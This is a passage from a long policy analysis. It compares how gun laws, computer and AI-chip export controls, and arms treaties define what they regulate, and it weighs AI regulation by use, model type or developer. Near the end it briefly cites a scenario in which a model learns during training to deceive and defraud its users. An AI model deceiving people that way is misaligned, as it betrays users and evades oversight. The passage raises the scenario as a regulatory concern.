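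The simulation can't show what a law would do, because it assumes that the same people fire the same number of shots and hit the same parts of the body. Real shooters limited to a .22 might fire more often or turn to rifles, and many would keep the guns they have. Braga and Cook cite a RAND survey in which experts estimated how many prevented gun homicides would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90 percent among experts who favoured permissive gun laws and 20 percent among those who favoured restrictive ones. Applied to the 39.5 percent fall, these medians imply a net reduction equal to between 4 and 32 percent of gun homicides.

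The natural experiment is also open to doubt because shooters with larger guns may have been more determined or more skilled in ways that wounds and shots don't reveal. The data cover only shootings known to the police in one city over five years.

A regulator could accept all of Braga and Cook's results and still choose a number that has no effect on these shootings. Canada's limit of 10,000 joules, for example, is far above the energy of any gun in the Boston sample. A limit that changed the outcome of street shootings would have to rule out the 9 mm pistol, the most common gun in the sample. In the United States such a limit would face a legal obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2008 that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home.

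### Capacity: magazines and mass shootings

A magazine limit matters only when someone fires more shots than it allows without reloading. Most US states that have a limit set it at 10 rounds, while Colorado allows 15 and Delaware 17. Kleck cites an estimate that attackers fire fewer than four shots on average, made by Christopher Koper, the criminologist who led the 2004 study of the federal ban. A 10-round limit would change nothing in a typical shooting, so most of its benefit must come from the few attacks in which someone fires at a crowd.

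Louis Klarevas and two colleagues studied those attacks in 2019. They collected 69 shootings between 1990 and 2017 in which at least six victims died. The average death toll was 62 percent higher in the attacks with large magazines. Klarevas later relied on the study in *Supp Expert Report of Louis Klarevas* (2023), his evidence in defence of California's magazine limit.

That figure compares attacks, so it doesn't measure the effect of any law. To study the laws, they used a state panel with one row for each state in each year. One model estimated whether a state had such a shooting in a given year, and another estimated the number of deaths. Both controlled for ten other factors and for lasting differences between states, so in effect they compared each state's record with and without a limit. States with magazine limits had fewer of these shootings and fewer deaths.

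Koper estimated in 2020 that magazine limits could reduce deaths in mass shootings by 11 to 15 percent, probably as an upper bound. A 62 percent difference in deaths per attack can lead to a reduction of about this size because most attacks don't involve large magazines. *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy* cites an earlier finding by Koper that 19 percent of public mass shootings with four or more deaths involved them. Suppose the average attack without large magazines has a toll of 100 units, and the average attack with them has a toll of 162. Among 100 attacks, 19 with large magazines and 81 without, the total is then 19 × 162 + 81 × 100, or 11,178. If every attack had the lower toll, the total would be 10,000, about 11 percent less.

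This is an upper bound because it assumes that large magazines account for the whole difference. Kleck argues that they are mostly a sign of what the attacker intended. In the 23 mass shootings with large magazines that he studied, every attacker had more than one magazine, with an average of nearly six within immediate reach. In 74 percent of the cases, the attacker also had more than one gun. Someone so well prepared could fire just as many rounds from 10-round magazines, or switch guns instead of reloading.

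The same objection applies to calibre, but Braga and Cook tested it and found no link between calibre and the signs of intent. Kleck's figures, however, do link large magazines to planning and extra guns, so an unknown part of the 62 percent is probably due to the people who chose those magazines rather than to the magazines themselves.

Kleck also doubts that reloading slows an attacker down. Changing a magazine takes about two seconds, and in 22 of the 25 attacks for which he could calculate a rate of fire, the shooter already averaged at least two seconds between shots. But these averages include time spent walking around or looking for people, so a forced reload might still interrupt a burst of fire.

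In the 2012 attack on Sandy Hook Elementary School, the gunman fired 154 rounds in less than five minutes, according to CBS News. That takes at least five magazine changes with 30-round magazines and 15 with 10-round ones. At two seconds each, the ten extra changes would have added 20 seconds to the attack, which supports Kleck's view that a limit would barely change how many rounds an attacker can fire. A limit would also have created ten more pauses in the shooting, although police found partly emptied magazines at the school, which suggests that the gunman sometimes reloaded before he had to.

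Supporters of magazine limits care mainly about those gaps. The Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, argues that the time an attacker spends reloading can let victims escape or someone intervene. Washington State's legislature gave the same reason for its limit and said that both had happened. Kleck replies that he found only one shooting from 1994 to 2013 in which people tackled a gunman who may have been reloading. But his count doesn't include people who ran away during a pause, who are probably more numerous and much harder to document.

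The two sides also disagree about how often mass shooters use large magazines. Kleck estimates that 14.8 percent of US guns have them and says their share in mass shootings is no higher than chance would produce. Koper's figure of 19 percent is close. But *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy* also cites a figure of 67 percent from Klarevas's work on deadlier attacks. Part of this gap comes from how researchers select cases. If large magazines raise the death toll, or if the most determined attackers prefer them, they will appear more often in any list of only the worst attacks.

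### Two bans in one law

The 1994 law banned both assault weapons and new magazines holding more than 10 rounds. Both bans ran from 1994 to 2004, so national figures can't show which of them had an effect.

In the most recent attempt to measure the law's overall effect, Lundberg and colleagues counted 184 public mass shootings with at least four deaths between 1966 and 2022, 34 of them during the ten-year ban. They fitted separate trends to the five-year moving average of shootings before, during and after the ban, controlling for the national homicide rate. The average rose by 0.10 shootings a year before the ban, fell by 0.06 a year during it, and rose by 0.20 a year afterwards. By extending the trends, they estimated that the ban prevented 5 shootings while it lasted and that keeping it until 2022 might have prevented up to 38 more.

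The second estimate is much less certain, because it extends a ten-year trend for another 18 years. The overlapping five-year averages also make the results look more precise than they are. Neighbouring averages share four of their five years, so the 53 data points contain far less independent information than 53 separate years would.

Dividing the effect between the two bans requires one estimate for the class ban and another for the capacity ban. Because the bans applied together, any two estimates that add up to five prevented shootings fit the national record equally well, so the class ban might have prevented all five or none.

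The available data also combine the two. Lundberg and colleagues counted a shooting as an assault-weapon case if at least one gun was an assault weapon or had a large magazine, so a shooting with an ordinary pistol and a 15-round magazine would qualify. Everytown Research, part of a group that campaigns for gun control, uses a similar combined category in finding that such shootings lead to 400 percent more victims. Neither analysis can help a legislator who wants to pass only one of the bans.

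Separating the effects of assault-weapon bans and magazine bans requires places that have only one of them, as some US states do. The Rockefeller Institute (2021) reported on a study of state laws that found magazine bans showed promise in reducing the number of victims in mass public shootings. Assault-weapon bans did not appear to affect how often such shootings happened. The magazine result fits the idea that capacity mainly changes the number of people hit.

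Few states allow a clean comparison between magazine limits and assault-weapon bans. Kleck lists 13 states that have a magazine limit. Ten of them are also among the 11 states with assault-weapon bans listed in Missoula Current's *Supreme Court appears split over AR-15 ban in gun rights case*. That leaves Colorado, Vermont and Hawaii, and Hawaii's limit covers only pistol magazines. A legislature that wanted to learn which measure works could introduce them at different times.

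Lundberg and colleagues also conclude that mass shooters who couldn't get these guns and magazines did not switch to others. They base this on the fairly flat trend in shootings with other guns. One of them, the criminologist James Alan Fox, had taken a different view in 2012, writing that mass killers find the means whatever the legal obstacles (quoted in NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban*, 2026). The flat trend is some evidence that attackers didn't all switch, but there were too few shootings to rule out that several did.

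### What the ratings can and can't detect

RAND has reviewed this research repeatedly since 2016. The fifth and last planned edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition (RAND, 2026). It rates the evidence on a scale of inconclusive, limited, moderate and supportive. The table gives the ratings for the two bans as quoted by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which opposes both bans.

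| Outcome | Assault-weapon bans | Large-magazine bans |
|---|---|---|
| All homicides | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Firearm homicides | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Mass shootings and deaths in them | Inconclusive | Limited evidence of a reduction |

*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports the same rating for the effect of magazine bans on mass shootings, as does Kleck. NRA-ILA concludes from the review that the evidence doesn't show that either ban affects violent crime, but leaves out the one rating that favours magazine bans.

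That rating is based on little evidence. According to Kleck, RAND considered five studies of the two bans and mass shootings. One found 48 percent fewer mass shootings in states with magazine bans, but RAND warned that the study's statistical method may give biased results when events are so rare. Another study with fewer problems found only a weak association in the same direction.

An inconclusive rating doesn't mean that a law has no effect. RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) explains that a result short of statistical significance usually means the study was too weak to detect the law's effect. This problem is severe for mass shootings. If they happen independently, the number in a decade will typically differ from the long-run average by about the square root of that average. Lundberg and colleagues' estimate implies about 39 shootings in the decade without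 the ban, so the typical difference would be about 6. Even if the ban had done nothing, there would be about a 24 percent chance of seeing 34 or fewer.

At 3.9 shootings a year, a study would need more than a century of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, even with the underlying rate known exactly. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* found no statistically significant change in deaths from mass homicide after Canada banned certain military-style guns and limited magazine capacity. That result is hard to interpret because the study could also have missed a real fall.

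Counting all gun homicides gives much larger numbers but hides the effect of a magazine limit. Lundberg and colleagues put firearm homicides at about 20,000 a year in the United States, with public mass shootings making up less than 1 percent of them. Even a limit that prevented every public mass shooting would lower the total by less than 1 percent, too little to stand out from ordinary year-to-year changes.

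Calibre is easier to study than magazine size because it affects the chance of death in every shooting, and 367 cases from one city were enough to show a large difference. Magazine size affects the number of victims, mostly in rare attacks, so its effect is still uncertain after decades of national data. A regulator who demanded the same statistical proof for both would tend to favour a calibre rule, even if a magazine limit would save more lives for each gun owner it burdens. Before comparing results, it helps to ask which deaths each rule could prevent and how many of them a study would have to observe. According to RAND's 2022 essay, policymakers who lack good studies have to rely on weaker evidence and on whether the proposed mechanism is plausible.

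### The Supreme Court case

The US Supreme Court is considering whether governments may ban AR-15s and similar rifles as a class. The case, number 25-238, began as Viramontes v. Cook County and is now Khaya v. Cook County. The justices heard it on 2 December 2026, together with a challenge to Connecticut's ban, and CBS News expects a decision by early July 2027.

AP reported that four justices seemed inclined to strike down the bans and three to uphold them, leaving Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett likely to decide. The court may not rule on the Cook County ban. Fox 32 Chicago's *Supreme Court to hear arguments over Cook County assault weapons ban* reported that the court dismissed Cutberto Viramontes from the case on 23 November, and that the county then asked it to drop the case as moot. The justices put off the question of mootness until the argument.

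Much of the argument concerned what sets the class apart. Barrett suggested that most of the danger of an AR-15 comes from its semiautomatic action, which it shares with handguns that the court has already protected. Elizabeth Prelogar, defending the bans, cited per-unit performance in reply: rate of fire, recoil, accuracy, range and bullet speed. If those make the rifles dangerous, a legislature could base the rule on them, and the rule would then also cover an equally powerful rifle without the listed features.

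The challengers argue that the Constitution protects guns in common use. Justice Neil Gorsuch called this a difficult test, because a legislature that waited until a gun became popular could lose the power to regulate it. Barrett and Justice Elena Kagan suggested that states might be able to regulate the rifles heavily without banning them, for example through licences or high taxes. States could then still use the class to decide which rifles face other rules, even if the court rejected it as the basis for a ban.

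Separate cases deal with magazine limits. When Kleck filed his brief on 4 September 2026, the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether to hear Duncan v. Bonta, a challenge to California's limit. A ruling on rifles may influence that case, but Kleck, whose brief opposes both kinds of ban, argues that they raise separate legal issues.

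## When controlled units can be combined: the record of computer export controls

A hundred computers can share one calculation, so a buyer facing a limit on the power of a single computer can use several permitted machines in place of one forbidden machine. This kind of substitution is rarely a problem for gun laws, because a hundred pistols cannot be combined into a cannon.

The United States has restricted computer exports since the 1940s to keep rival states from using them for nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other military work. At first it had almost no competitors at the top of the market. After Japan began making supercomputers, the two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports, and for seven years they used a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced this class rule with a per-unit rule that counted any computer rated at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical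 operations per second) or more as a supercomputer.

The rating came from a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance, which combined the speed of a computer's processors with the length of the numbers they handled. Officials could calculate the rating from the hardware without running any software. But the industry's computers soon exceeded the limit. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise it because her company's products were now above it. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

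### A lower and an upper bound

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, set out a way to choose such a limit by evidence instead of bargaining. It started from three premises behind the policy: some important military problems need powerful computers, some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can in practice control who gets the computers. There is no reason for the control unless the first two premises hold, and it can't work without the third.

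They derived two bounds from these premises. The lower bound is the power of the best computer that is already too common to control. The upper bound is the least power needed for any important military use that requires more than the lower bound. A government that sets its limit below the lower bound is trying to restrict machines that anyone can get, while one that sets it above the upper bound is freeing the machines it most wants to withhold.

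To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues compared the best computers built in Russia, China and India with the best Western ones that officials could no longer track. The Western machines were more powerful, so their performance set the bound. A computer is hard to track if it is small and cheap, if dealers sell it, if its owner can upgrade it without help, and if a second-hand market exists. Having many installations also makes tracking difficult, and companies' estimates of how many it takes ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

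Silicon Graphics' Challenge series met most of these conditions. A buyer could get a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors without the maker knowing until it matched a version costing over a million. The estimated lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, assuming that a new model takes about two years to become uncontrollable. It was expected to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

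For the upper bound, they asked people who did the military work to name the least powerful computer that would be adequate, and looked up its rating. They also used Defense Department data on several hundred applications. Deadlines often determined how powerful the computer had to be, since one that takes an hour to identify an incoming missile is useless even if its result is accurate.

Most applications needed little computing power, and many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. A country could use equipment that was already widely available to design a first-generation nuclear weapon and do significant code-breaking, two of the main uses officials had cited to justify the controls. But one group of applications, including developing acoustic sensors and processing some radar images, needed around 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, needed about 10,000 or more.

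This left a usable range of roughly 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. A limit near the bottom would cover every application that could be controlled but would be out of date within a year or so, and Goodman and colleagues thought it might work best as a trigger for investigating a sale more closely. A limit near 7,000 would last longer and leave very few additional applications uncontrolled. They saw little reason to go higher, because the economic gain would be small and several of the sensor and radar applications would fall below the limit.

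The upper bound was the weaker of the two estimates because it reflected how Americans did the work, and scientists with poorer computers may write more efficient programs. The study also took only about three months.

### When the bounds cross

The two bounds tend to move towards each other, because improvements in ordinary computers raise the lower bound while better algorithms reduce the power a given application needs. Once the bounds cross for an application, no limit on hardware can keep a determined country from carrying it out. Goodman and colleagues forecast that this would happen by 1997 for the group of applications at 7,000 MTOPS and before 2000 for much of the group above 10,000.

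The policy can survive the crossing because new applications appear that need more powerful computers. Goodman and colleagues estimated, for example, that processing the signals from a planned type of towed sonar in real time would need at least 120,000 MTOPS. A government can give up control of the less demanding applications and raise its limit to just below what the next group needs. This works as long as there is a wide gap between the most powerful uncontrollable computer and the most powerful computer of any kind. Goodman and colleagues warned that the gap could close if manufacturers began to assemble their most powerful machines from widely available parts, in which case no limit would work.

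They recommended a review at least once a year. Part of it would take little work, because vendors' brochures and market research would show how far the lower bound had moved. Reviewing the military applications would take much more.

### How the limit rose

In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limit for these countries rose. It began at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The table gives the civilian limit until August 2000, and then the general limit that replaced both.

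| Announced | Power allowed without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose more than fifteenfold in the last two and a half years. The final figure was reportedly based on a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The server was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, and the new limit allowed companies to sell it.

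McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office, criticised how the executive branch had made such decisions. Officials had raised the limits because computers of a given power were widely available, without working out which military uses each increase would help. They had followed the lower bound and largely neglected the upper one. No law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

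Enforcement was difficult even for single machines. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. The machine came back to the United States only after officials discovered it. By January 2002, US inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits to check how exported computers were being used.

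The larger problem was that buyers could exceed the limit by combining computers that were each below it. In 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Sixteen computers at the top of that range add up to 192,000 MTOPS, just over the limit for one machine, and nobody needed a licence to buy them. A congressional committee had already found in 1999 that Chinese users were linking weaker computers together.

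Such sums overstate what a cluster can do. Goodman and colleagues explain that a cluster's usefulness depends on how much calculation each computer can do before it has to exchange data with the others. Jobs that split into many separate problems, such as analysing thousands of images, run very well on a cluster. In a weather forecast, however, each part of the map affects the parts around it, so the computers constantly have to wait for one another's results. The ordinary networks of 1995 were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer in both speed and delay.

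For that reason, Goodman and colleagues did not let clusters set the lower bound, although they judged most clusters impossible to control. They estimated that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could run adequately on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. A limit on single machines still had some effect on the remaining third, and on computers that had to fit into an aircraft or ship.

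### The 2006 formula

By 2001 the congressional auditors, CSIS and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had all called for an end to the MTOPS measure. CSIS went furthest, arguing that no single number could measure the performance of such systems. Others thought an imperfect measure was better than none.

The government kept a single number but changed what it counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, put into US law a formula that the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, had agreed on in December 2005. The bureau's main complaint was that the old formula rated cheap machines built from mass-market processors as equal to vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which makes it especially good at some scientific and military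 calculations. The old formula also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had come to perform in great quantity for sound and video. Counting these operations could overstate the processors' scientific power by up to a factor of two.

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives each processor a weight:

Adjusted Peak Performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

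The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of FLOP/s), which a vector machine reached at a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and a non-vector machine at 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The weights add a class distinction to a performance rule, so the more common non-vector machines could be three times as fast as vector machines before reaching the limit.

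The Bureau of Industry and Security considered adding memory or connection speed to the formula, but concluded that these would be hard to define or would require more confidential data from manufacturers. It set the lower bound at 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The bureau used the formula to control special-order machines that clusters couldn't easily replicate, not to stop people from building clusters.

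Dropping short numbers made sense for the scientific work of the time, but it later made the formula a poor fit for AI. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so AI chips get most of their speed from numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The Nvidia A100, for example, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but at most 19.5 trillion on 64-bit numbers. The 2006 formula would count only the smaller figure.

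### From computers to chips

In October 2022 the United States began to control exports of individual AI chips to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the older rule's metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, measures many chips together, while the new control measures a single chip. A computer that contains even one controlled chip also falls under the new rules, because sellers could otherwise avoid them by building the chip into a larger product.

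The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition addressed the cluster problem, since a fast chip with slow connections is less useful in a large group.

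But because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid them by changing just one. The A100 scored 312 × 16, or 4,992, and had a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia brought out the A800 for China, with the same processing speed and a connection speed of 400. It then made the same kind of change to its newer H100 to produce the H800. Gun makers had responded to the 1994 assault-weapons ban in much the same way. The slower connections were a handicap, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

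The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping connection speed from the test. (Confusingly, one of its replies to public comments says that it kept the parameter.) It also replaced the earlier performance measure, whose "operations" some companies had found ambiguous, with total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length of the numbers in bits

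Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so TPP equals the usual speed figure times the bit length. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The rule added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts made with modern manufacturing processes. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lighter control covers data-centre chips that fall below these levels but have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

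The density threshold is meant to stop manufacturers from splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones that the customer could connect. The H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so the strict control would apply. A tenth of an H100 would escape the control because its TPP would be just under 1,600, but the buyer would have to connect ten of them to match the performance of one H100.

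Nvidia responded with the H20. It has about the same area as the H100, but with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 |

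The H20's TPP is just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so even the lighter control did not apply. Because the revised rule no longer counted connection speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the same fast connections as the H100, which in that respect made it easier to combine than the A800 had been.

### Seven weaker chips for one strong one

On paper, one H100 equals about 6.7 H20s (15,824 ÷ 2,368), so a buyer would need seven H20s to match one, though the true number depends on the job.

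Training a large model resembles the weather forecast, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Replacing 1,000 H100s with 6,700 H20s means coordinating many more chips, which spend some of their time waiting. If the larger group loses an extra 10 percent of its time, the buyer needs 7.4 H20s per H100 instead of 6.7. The buyer also pays more for electricity. An H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so 6.7 H20s use almost four times as much power as the H100 they replace.

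One H20 can be better than one H100 at generating text with a finished model, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. To produce each new word, the system has to read the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of reading often matters more than the speed of arithmetic. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, while the H100 can read about 3,350. Answering separate users also splits easily into separate jobs, so it doesn't need one large, tightly connected group of chips.

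A per-chip limit thus mostly raises the cost of training rather than preventing it, and it may have little effect on some kinds of inference. Raising the cost can still be worthwhile. Goodman and colleagues counted export controls as a success when they forced a rival to spend more money, effort and time to get the same result. But a per-chip limit can't keep a wealthy buyer from reaching any particular total of computing capacity.

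There is also no clear upper bound for chips. In 1995 some military jobs needed a single computer of at least a certain power. AI training needs a certain total amount of computation, which a developer can get from fewer strong chips or more weak ones. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips, which the controls would hardly affect. The bureau replied that advanced chips are critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers used to design them. Both claims may be true, but neither establishes a minimum performance for a single chip.

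The lower bound also works differently, because how many good chips China can produce matters more than whether it can make one. The bureau acknowledged that its controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers. If those suppliers take it, the lower bound will rise partly because of the controls.

The government later gave memory speed a larger role. In April 2025 it began to require a licence to export the H20, and other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. Goodman and colleagues had made a similar proposal 30 years earlier, for a profile of each computer that would include its memory and connections, so that weakness in one area could offset strength in another. Such a profile leaves manufacturers less room to redesign around a single number, but it is harder to calculate and explain. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully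 understand even the 2022 rule.

### Limits on the total

The obvious way to account for combined chips is to count their total performance. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, did this by country. It left 18 close allies largely unrestricted and kept the existing bans on countries under arms embargoes, including China. It limited most other countries to 790 million TPP of advanced chips for 2025 to 2027, not counting separate allowances for approved companies. That is about 50,000 H100s or 158,000 A100s. Under this limit, a country could not get more total computing power by buying a larger number of weaker chips.

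But the limit on totals depended on the per-chip rule, because only chips under the strictest controls counted towards it. H20s did not count, so a country could have bought any number of them. Small orders were also exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty separate buyers could together have matched a whole country's allowance. A limit on totals therefore has to specify who counts as one holder and which small items count towards it.

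The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

The United States then moved towards allowing sales of more powerful chips to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Since then, officials have considered export applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Chips above these limits still face a presumption of denial.

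These ceilings, like the 190,000 MTOPS of 2002, closely match the specifications of particular products. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory speed of 4,800. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, just within both limits. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. Goodman and colleagues thought this kind of economic argument might justify a limit above the lower bound, provided that the gain outweighed the loss to security.

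The higher ceiling makes it much easier to match a faster chip by combining slower ones. Nvidia's later B200, which is still above the ceiling, has a TPP of about 36,000. On paper, matching one B200 would take about 15 H20s but only 2.3 H200s.

To compensate, the January 2026 rule adds a limit on volume. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

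This volume limit is relative, so it keeps Chinese purchases of a product below American ones without setting a fixed total. If American customers receive a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, totaling 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-ranking country over three years. The limit also applies to each product separately, so permitting a second chip model would add a second allowance. Some AI safety proposals would restrict how many of the chips a buyer may put in one cluster, but this limit does not.

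Counting shipments misses computing power used remotely, because a company can rent chips in another country without importing any. The January 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring the exporter to list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and the buyer to screen its customers. Exports to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

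### Counting launchers while warheads multiplied

Arms control treaties had the opposite problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile.

Both countries were then developing missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets, and the agreement did not limit these. The United States put 550 Minuteman III missiles, each able to carry three warheads, into silos that had mostly held single-warhead missiles. That raised the number of warheads in those silos from about 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher. The limit on the number of launchers led both sides to put more warheads on each one, whereas the limit on each chip led buyers to acquire more chips.

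Later treaties limited launchers and warheads together, which became practical once each side let the other's inspectors look at its missiles. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It still counted every bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many.

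## Controlling AI by kind of model, use or developer

The United States stopped controlling supercomputers by name in 1991, but many AI laws still start by defining a class of uses, models or developers. Lawmakers who regulate a class of uses assume that the danger lies in what people do with AI. Those who regulate a kind of model assume that it lies in the model's general ability, and those who regulate a type of developer assume that it depends on how a company builds, guards and runs its systems.

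### Uses

The EU AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Companies that supply systems for these uses have to manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, however powerful the system is. A small model trained on a company's past hiring can reject good applicants just as unfairly as a large one.

The Act bans some other uses. A 2026 amendment adds a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. (It also postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.) Generating such images is harmful however powerful the system is, so the ban needs no measure of power. A threshold on computing power could miss the most harmful systems, because models for different media need vastly different amounts of training compute, as Bommasani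 and colleagues point out.

Such a class can still be hard to define, because an ordinary image generator may be able to produce these pictures along with millions of harmless ones. A ban based on what a system can do may cover almost every image generator, but if the ban is based on what the maker says the system is for, the maker can sell the same tool as a photo editor, much as gun makers removed a bayonet mount.

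Use-based rules can also apply very widely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, banking and other services. But it defined a decision so broadly that many small steps leading to the final decision would also count. An employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement.

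Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer would face the same problem. The EU Act reduces this problem by exempting some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

A more basic limit of regulating AI by use is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns to deceive people during training. Its users could hardly detect this, and the model might defraud them. Lawmakers would also have to predict AI's dangerous uses while the number of uses is still growing.

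### Kinds of model

The EU Act therefore has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which apply whatever the model is later used for. It defines these models by their generality and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines California's equivalent, the "foundation model", as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

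A developer needs to know before training starts whether the law will apply, and neither definition makes this clear. A student's small language model may translate, summarise and answer questions, though poorly. It has learned from broad data and can adapt to many tasks, so it arguably meets all three of California's conditions. Lawyers could argue at length about how many tasks make a "wide range".

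Regulators have therefore added compute thresholds to their written definitions. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and California counts a foundation model as a "frontier model" only above 10²⁶. These thresholds exclude the student's model because it is weak. A weather-forecasting model is still excluded by the written definitions, however much computing power went into it, because it does only one job.

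The wording of a rule can also leave out a dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on particular kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area despite scoring poorly on general tests. A model trained only on biological data could be an example.

The EU left its regulators some room to correct mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues explain that regulators can treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to models that the numerical thresholds don't cover.

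### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer the main target of regulation. Their first reason is that an AI product may now combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding. What the product can do depends on the models, the scaffolding and the computing power used to run it. A developer could run hundreds of small models together, none of which would reach a threshold alone.

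Two models at the same company can also be more dangerous in combination than either is alone. Suppose one can carry out complex tasks by itself but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a much weaker one has that knowledge. Someone with access to both might do serious harm, even though testing each model separately would suggest a smaller risk.

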